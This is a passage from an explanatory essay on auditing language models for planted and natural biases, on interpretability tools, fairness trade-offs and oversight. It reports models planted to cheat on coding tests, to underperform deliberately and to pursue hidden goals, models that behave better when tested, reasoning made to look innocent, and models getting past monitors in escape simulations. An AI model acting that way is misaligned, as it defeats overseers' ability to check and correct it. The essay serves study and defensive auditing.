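A tool can also miss a planted bias because the model shows it too weakly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against the smaller Qwen3-14B. A model passed if it showed its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the unmodified Qwen model. Only 7 of the 13 passed. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that all their Llama models showed the planted behaviour more than the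 original model did, but a weakly planted behaviour could still lower every tool's score.

### When evidence does not lead to an answer

Several tools produced useful evidence that did not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents often did not use the tools they were given. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. On the behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably exposed, agents with the plain version succeeded only about 15% of the time. Both versions used the same technique, so most of the scaffolded version's improvement came from having another model write the prompts.

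Some tools led agents away from better strategies. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Agents with the summaries found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but found the behaviour concerning animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Steering the model towards honesty hurt agents' performance more, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the agents pursued these false admissions.

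Agents also failed to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the listed tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger investigator might do better with the same evidence. Still, the gap matters when choosing a tool, because one that looks informative in a demonstration may not improve an audit.

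### Planted decision rules

If a model would have revealed the same information in conversation, a white-box tool's apparent success may come from better questioning. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a test to rule this out. They trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma-2-2B, to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, based on ten listed attributes. Each copy followed a secret rule that used one to four of these attributes. A third of the copies learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation citing other attributes, and a third learned no explanation.

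An investigator saw ten decisions, plus the output of at most one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions. The table gives its average accuracy:

| Added to the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
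| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Vote over possible rules | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

When the model's answers were truthful, asking it about its planted biases worked best. Otherwise, the best tool was relevance patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each attribute affects the decision. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing provided no reliable additional benefit.

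The method in the last row is an ordinary program that needs no access to the model's internals. It finds rules of the right form that fit the ten decisions and takes a vote among them. When the model gave false explanations, the program nearly matched relevance patching, but it had the advantage of being given the form of the rule. Relevance patching was better at identifying which attributes the rule used. When the model gave no explanation, relevance patching scored 78.4% on a measure that combines missed and wrongly named attributes, compared with 68.0% for the voting program and 61.6% for the ten decisions alone.

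Zhong and colleagues also examined why the other tools failed. A car's colour appears in the activations whether or not the rule uses it, so a tool that detects what the model represents will find colour either way. Probes have the same limitation. Scores from the gradient methods separated the attributes in the rule from the rest with an AUC above 0.79, while scores from sparse autoencoders did no better than chance. AuditBench did not include a gradient method, so its weak white-box results may not apply to all white-box tools. But ranking attributes by gradient is easiest when they are already listed, as in these decisions, and an open conversation has no such list.

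### Tools that describe activations in words

An activation oracle is a language model that answers ordinary questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made one by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study. The oracle's prompt contains a question and a row of placeholder tokens. At an early layer, the researchers add one activation $v$ from the model under study to the oracle's own activation $h$ at each placeholder:

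$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The scaling makes the added vector as long as the activation already there. The oracle then answers the question in text.

It learned from about a million examples. Some asked about instructions the model had received, some asked yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive, and the rest asked for the words just before or after the activations. None of the examples used a model with a planted secret. Training took ten hours on one high-end chip for a model with 8 billion weights.

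Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models with planted secrets. Some of these had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box tool. Other models had learned to treat every user as a man, or every user as a woman, while denying that they knew the user's gender. The oracle also did better than the earlier white-box tools on these models. It matched or beat the best tool of any kind on three of four tasks.

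In the tests of secret-keeping, the researchers knew what kind of secret to look for and asked about it directly. An auditor who doesn't know what is hidden has to ask more general questions. AuditBench is closer to that situation. In its tests, activation oracles were one of the two best white-box tools but did worse than the scaffolded black-box tools.

The oracle's answers also need checking. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites tests in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to verify, and finds that an oracle's stated confidence is almost useless for predicting whether it is right. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts, so an oracle's never mentioning gender is weak evidence that the activations contain no information about it. Most of these results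 come from oracles that read one layer at a time. A newer method, which *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses as a comparison, supplies activations from every layer.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained models to describe their own behaviour instead. They fine-tuned about 600 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a planted behaviour, and then trained an adapter, one small set of extra weights that makes any of them describe its behaviour when asked. Like WeightBias, the adapter learns from many models with known biases, but it takes fewer resources to build because all the versions start from the same model.

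On AuditBench, an agent with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time. In the same comparison, agents succeeded 53% of the time with the next-best tool and 44% with the best white-box tool. Sheshadri and colleagues had measured 58.0% for their best tool, so the adapter's lead may be closer to one point than six.

The adapter also produces false reports. Shenoy and colleagues applied it to two models that deliberately underperform on tests, and 33.0% of its answers mentioned this behaviour. But 15.8% of its answers about AuditBench models, which do not deliberately underperform, mentioned it too. A single report is therefore weak evidence, and an auditor would have to compare rates across models. In a model with 52 planted behaviours that all served one hidden goal, the adapter revealed 16 of the behaviours but never the goal.

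### How closely planted biases resemble natural ones

Narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces, which may give white-box tools an advantage in tests on planted biases. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to reduce this advantage by planting behaviours in two ways and mixing ordinary conversations into one of the datasets, but they accept that their models may still be unusually easy to audit.

Planted biases are also stronger than most of the natural ones researchers have measured. Adebayo and colleagues required a signal to change more than 85% of predictions, while the unverbalized biases Arcuschin and colleagues found in hiring, loans and admissions shifted decisions by 3.4 percentage points on average. Serna and colleagues' results suggest that detection rates would fall for weaker biases. AuditBench did not vary bias strength in this way, so its success rates may not apply to a bias that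 changes one decision in thirty.

A planted behaviour may also be more deliberate than one learned in ordinary training. The AuditBench models receive an instruction saying that they are PRISM-4, and many were trained on descriptions of how PRISM-4 behaves. They can therefore act out a role that they could also describe. A preference that a model picked up from millions of unrelated texts may have no such description in the network for an oracle or an adapter to find.

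Shenoy and colleagues measured one part of this difference. They usually train the adapter on the original model and add the hidden behaviour afterwards. In two such cases, the model described its behaviour in 22% and 26% of answers. When the behaviour was added before the adapter was trained, the rates fell to 8% and 10%, which was still better than direct questioning, which never exposed either behaviour. Natural biases from pretraining resemble this second case because they are already in the model when the adapter is trained.

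*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test on natural behaviour. Its pipeline runs a model on real user requests, picks out unexpected behaviour and investigates it by editing the prompt. Gemma-3-27B, for example, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. The function's parameter names, "max" and "min", caused the error. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 answers.

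Such experiments provide known answers without a planted bias. The researchers gave another language model, the predictor, the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it whether the edit would change the behaviour. Edits that shifted the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 points counted as true causes, and edits that shifted it by 15 points or less counted as false causes. Some predictors could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a description of each activation.

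None of the three tools improved the predictions for either of the two main models tested. The result was the same with predictors from three companies, and after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night trying to improve how the predictor used each tool, so a weak predictor is unlikely to be the explanation. The tools' outputs usually described both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever linked them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

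The tools may fail here because the behaviours are natural or because the task is different. In AuditBench the agent must discover an unknown behaviour, while here the predictor is given the behaviour and must judge its cause. A tool that reports what a model represents could help with discovery and still be useless for judging causes, as Zhong and colleagues found for planted rules. Running the same prediction task on models with planted biases would separate the two explanations. If the tools helped there, the earlier successes would probably depend on the planting. If they failed there too, the difficulty would lie in inferring the cause of a decision from a description of activations.

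## What control over biases contributes to aligning systems with human values

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act on the goals and values that people want them to have. Researchers often count bias work as part of it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of practical uses of interpretability, places fairness and bias under alignment, next to safety and reliability. How much bias research can contribute to alignment depends on how closely a bias resembles a more dangerous fault, such as a goal that a system pursues without its developers' knowledge.

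### What biases and hidden goals have in common

Training can produce a bias or an alignment failure without anyone choosing it. Ordinary tests can miss both, and the model may not mention them in its written reasoning. Sycophancy is an example of both, since the model's answers shift with the user's opinion in a way its developers did not want.

Biases are a useful first test for interpretability tools because researchers can measure them. Counterfactual pairs show how many hiring decisions change with the applicant's name, so researchers can compare an internal tool's output with a known effect. No such figure exists for a goal that nobody has identified. A tool that misses the effect of a name will probably have difficulty detecting a hidden goal too. However, a bias that changes one decision in thirty may leave a fainter trace than a goal that affects most of a model's behaviour, so a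 tool could miss the bias and still find the goal.

Some methods for controlling biases apply directly to alignment. Developers worry that a model may behave better when a scenario looks like a test. This difference is a bias, and researchers can compute a direction for it by comparing matching scenarios that do and don't look like tests. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic steered the model along such directions to suppress its internal representation of being tested. The model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios, so its ordinary test results had probably been too favourable.

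### Where the comparison breaks down

Anthropic's researchers already suspected that signs of a test mattered. With an unknown goal, nobody knows what to vary between the two inputs, and using pairs can even hide the goal. Suppose an activation is the sum of a part $c$ from the text, a part $a$ from the attribute that differs between the two versions, and a part $g$ that the goal adds to every input. Subtracting one version from the other gives

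$$(c + a_1 + g) - (c + a_2 + g) = a_1 - a_2,$$

and the goal has disappeared. Comparing the model with an earlier version of itself would keep $g$, as the Activation Difference Lens does for fine-tuning. But if the goal formed gradually during pretraining, there may be no clean earlier version to compare with.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes separate arguments about misalignment known to the company, unknown misalignment that depends on context, and unknown misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour. The context-dependent kind is closest to a bias, because counterfactual pairs could expose it once someone guessed the trigger. Subtracting one member of a pair from the other would not expose pervasive misalignment.

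Sharkey and colleagues distinguish methods that search for a concept chosen in advance from those that do not need one, such as sparse autoencoders. The second group can in principle reveal biases that nobody thought to look for, but the investigators in AuditBench often failed to recognise which features mattered.

Rare failures are a separate difficulty. Auditors can detect a small hiring bias by averaging over thousands of decisions, each of which does limited harm, but a hidden goal might lead to a single catastrophic action. If a model passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about $3/n$. After 3,000 clean tests, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 failures a day in a system that handles a million requests daily. This limit holds only if the tests resemble real use.

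A bias also gives a system no reason to act differently under examination, whereas a goal of its own might. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the possibility of such deception a central argument for looking inside models. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he compares talking to a model to find out whether it is deceptive to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers might reveal something, but nobody should rely on them.

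Biases are often harder to judge, once found, than other influences on a model's behavior. Almost everyone would agree that a model should not secretly sabotage its developers' work. People disagree much more about whether a preference for Spanish speakers is acceptable when hiring for a particular job, or whether a model should say "she" after "nurse" as often as workforce statistics suggest. Interpretability tools can show that an attribute affects a model's output, but deciding whether it should requires a judgment about values.

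### Two kinds of fairness that conflict

People who agree that a system should be fair may still want incompatible things. For example, a lender might have 100 applicants in each of two groups, of whom 50 in group A and 20 in group B would repay a loan. In both groups, the lender's model approves 80% of those who would repay (true positives) and 20% of those who would not (false positives).

| | Group A | Group B |
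|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50 | 20 |
| Approved and would repay | 40 | 16 |
| Approved and would not repay | 10 | 16 |
| Approved in total | 50 | 32 |
| Precision (share of approved applicants who repay) | 80% | 50% |

The model makes errors at the same rates in both groups, but an approval is a much less reliable sign of repayment in group B. With a base rate $p$ (the share who would repay), the precision is

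$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.8\,p}{0.8\,p + 0.2\,(1-p)}.$$

It depends on $p$, so equal error rates give unequal precision whenever the base rates differ.

The lender could instead demand 80% precision in both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that shows what would follow:

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\cdot\text{true positive rate}.$$

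For group B, with the true positive rate kept at 80%, this comes to 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%. Applicants who would not repay would then be four times as likely to get a loan if they belonged to group A. Reaching 5% would also require better predictions for group B, because if the lender only made approval stricter for that group, it would turn away more people who would have repaid.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result. Except in special cases, such as perfect prediction or equal base rates, no risk score can both match the actual rate of outcomes in each group and give people with the same outcome the same average score in every group.

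The conflict between measures of fairness became public in 2016 over COMPAS, a score that US courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the score had labelled Black people high-risk about twice as often as white people. The company behind the score replied that a high score was about equally predictive for both groups. Both statements can be true when recorded rates of reoffending differ between the groups. These records may reflect biased policing, so a group's recorded rate may not match its actual rate of reoffending.

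Editing activations cannot settle which kind of equality matters. The lender's model could produce every number in the table without ever using group membership, if the groups differ in income or savings. Counterfactual pairs would then show no bias, because changing only the group would never change a decision. These pairs test whether otherwise identical applications get identical treatment, which is a different standard from equal error rates or equal precision.

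The data researchers use to compute a direction can also determine which standard they apply. If they use counterfactual pairs, the difference of means mostly represents the group, and erasing it preserves any real difference in income. If they use ordinary applicants, the difference also includes the average income gap, so erasing it brings approval rates closer together but discards some information about who can repay. Both standards are defensible, and an engineer who picks one because its data is easier to collect makes a moral choice without noticing.

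### Who chooses the values

Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that the technical question of how to give a system values can't be fully separated from the question of which values to give it. He distinguishes six possible targets for alignment: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests, and values. In the lending case, these targets can differ. A model that learned a bank's revealed preferences from its past approvals would reproduce any discrimination in them, even if the bank's managers now want to end it.

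Because people hold different moral beliefs, Gabriel thinks the main task is to find principles they could accept as fair, rather than to find the one true morality and build it in. He considers three ways to find such principles: looking for overlap between moral traditions, with human rights as a candidate; working out what people would choose if they did not know their own position in society; and combining people's views by voting or deliberation.

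These procedures may not resolve the loan case. Someone who did not know which group they belonged to might care most about getting a loan if they could repay it, which favours equal true positive rates. They might also worry about getting a loan they couldn't repay, which favours high precision. But the procedures do open the choice to argument, which is better than leaving it to whoever trains the model.

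Interpretability can help by showing people what they are choosing between. If a bank knows that its model responds to formal English, its customers and regulators can argue about whether it should. Amodei points out that the law already requires lenders to explain mortgage decisions, so they can't use models nobody can explain. But explanations only help if they are accurate, and a model can easily give a plausible reason that leaves out ethnicity, as it did with the janitor's loan application.

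### When a measure becomes a target

Training a model against a measurement of bias can make the measurement unreliable. Suppose developers add a penalty to training whenever a probe detects gender in the activations. Training can reduce the penalty by removing the information about gender, or by storing it in a form that the probe no longer detects. The penalty is equally low either way, so it does not favour removing the information over hiding it.

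In the invented résumés from the first section, the group averages differed by (2, −2), and later weights of 1 and 0.5 produced a bias of 1 point. A probe that subtracts the second entry from the first would find a gap of 4. Suppose training then changes the difference between the averages to (⅔, ⅔). The probe would now find a gap of zero, but the bias would still be ⅔ + ⅓ = 1, so developers would see a perfect result for a model that is as biased as before.

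In this example, a new probe fitted to the new activations would find the gap again. Developers can therefore keep some tests out of training and use them only for checking. That protection weakens if they adjust the model after every failed check, because this also selects for whatever passes the test. Counterfactual pairs are more reliable because they measure the decision itself, but training on one set of pairs could still fix the bias only for the names and job adverts in that set.

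Goodhart's law applies to a model's written reasoning. A grader that penalises suspicious reasoning may teach a model to write more innocent-looking text without changing what it does. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's essay on Anthropic's August report, lists the exposure of reasoning text to such grading among the problems the company disclosed. The disclosure does not establish that the text became misleading, but it gives auditors a reason to trust the text less.

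### How much to rely on interpretability

Amodei's long-term aim is a "brain scan" that would find most of an advanced model's serious faults, including deception, power-seeking and ways to bypass its safeguards. In 2025 he expected interpretability to reach this point within five to ten years, and wrote that Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He based his optimism on the discovery of more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet and on early work tracing circuits, but noted that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

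He also describes scanning a model, treating it and scanning it again, as a doctor might. The analogy is weaker than it looks because training against a scan could change what the scan detects, whereas using scans to guide treatment doesn't change how tumours appear on them.

The results on bias do not yet support relying on such scans. Internal tools worked best when researchers already knew which attribute to look for, and they often did worse than black-box tools when the task was to discover something. These results do not refute Amodei's main argument, which concerns what outside tests may be unable to reveal even in principle. But that argument supports developing better tools and is not evidence that the present ones work.

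AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) responds to Amodei's essay by arguing that large models are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by following each molecule. A model's weights can take up terabytes, so a summary short enough for a person to grasp would have to leave out most of the detail, and the omitted exceptions may be the dangerous cases.

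It also cites weaknesses in earlier interpretability work. Some heat maps for image models barely changed when researchers replaced the weights in some of the network's layers with random values. A neuron in BERT that seemed to have a clear meaning on one dataset responded to quite different sentences on another. DeepMind spent months tracing how the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model did one task, and the explanation became less accurate when the format of the questions changed slightly. DeepMind later gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

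A network's size is a strong reason to doubt that anyone can explain it completely, but a weaker reason to doubt that they can answer a narrow question about it. For example, researchers can accurately state that an applicant's name shifts interview decisions by 11 points without summarising the whole network. The argument from interpretability research's past record is harder to dismiss, and much of the later evidence on circuits and sparse features is consistent with it.

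AI Frontiers proposes working from the top down instead, by studying patterns across many neurons and then strengthening or suppressing them. The hiring edits that removed race and gender directions show what this can achieve. But someone has to name the concept first, so these methods do not solve the problem of a goal nobody suspects. Both essays also come from people with a stake in the outcome. Amodei runs a company that invests heavily in mechanistic interpretability, and the AI Frontiers essay promotes methods its own side helped to develop.

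One reason to start with behavioural tests is that nearly every study of internal tools uses the model's behaviour to check whether the tool was right. To test for a known bias in a specific decision, an auditor can also compare the model's outputs on paired inputs without examining its internals. Internal access becomes more valuable when the auditor wants to know what causes a difference in outputs, or suspects that the model behaves differently outside the test.

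Several researchers want to judge interpretability by what people can do with it. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team says it has moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on specific safety problems, and that it measures progress on practical tasks that stand in for the real goal. The team advises starting with simple methods, such as prompting, probing or reading a model's reasoning, and designing new ones only when these have failed. Neel Nanda, a founder of the field who works at DeepMind, now thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast.

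Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that the field lacks good evaluation criteria more than it lacks new methods. They propose asking whether a finding supports concrete decisions outside interpretability research, though they still want exploratory work to continue.

Bias research suits this approach because a gap in interview rates matters to employers and applicants whatever anyone thinks of the theory. It also shows how a practical measure can mislead. A team that measured progress only by BBQ would have credited FairSteer's vector with reducing stereotypes, when much of the gain probably came from the model answering "not enough information" more often.

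A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* defends basic research by arguing that nobody can foresee the uses of the most important discoveries. Newton, for example, could hardly have predicted what mechanics would make possible. This is a fair reason to fund some work without an immediate use, but not to rely on a particular tool today, because the same argument applies equally to research that leads nowhere.

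### What developers do, and what outsiders can check

Developers already use internal tools to investigate models before release, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Amodei also describes an exercise in which one team at Anthropic planted a fault in a model and several others tried to find it. More than one team succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. He thinks it is too early to require such tests by law, but he wants companies to disclose how they use interpretability before release.

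Outsiders who want to use interpretability tools on a closed model depend on its developer. The developer could compute the activations for pairs of inputs an auditor supplies and return the results, but the auditor would have to trust that the developer had used the right model and reported everything.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of risks from AI agents used inside the companies, for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In its own August report, Anthropic made a safety case that catastrophic harm from misalignment was unlikely. In October, METR published a review of that case by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were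 limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

It is hard to be confident that a model is aligned, partly because different lines of evidence can share a blind spot. Anthropic combined four lines of evidence to argue that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in its models: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an analysis of how it had trained the models in question, and tests of those models. Suppose that each line would look reassuring for 30% of misaligned models. All four would then look reassuring for less than 1% of misaligned models if they were independent, but for as many as 30% if they shared a blind spot. Researchers could help measure this overlap by planting biases in models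 and counting how often different methods miss the same one.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Access has since widened. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would be able to use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). The company gave up its veto over publication of their risk analysis but kept the right to redact it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up the company's research,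 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but readers can't check much of the reasoning. Results on bias should be easier to publish, because a gap in interview rates reveals little that would help a competitor.

### Models that are becoming harder to monitor

Checks before release cannot catch everything, so developers also monitor models in use. Often a second language model reads an agent's actions and written reasoning and tries to stop it before it does harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026), which draws on 25 expert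 interviews, warns that the basis for such oversight could weaken.

By December, tests of new models had confirmed part of that warning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the same trend. In simulations where the institute told models to escape from weak security restrictions, recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier models did.

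Unverbalized biases are a mild form of this problem. When Claude Sonnet 4 left ethnicity out of its reasons for loan decisions, a monitor reading those reasons would have missed the bias. Tools that read activations become more important as written reasoning becomes less informative, but the institute finds that other methods cannot yet fully replace written reasoning. Developers who add an internal monitor could first test it on biases they have already measured with counterfactual pairs, then repeat the test after each model update.
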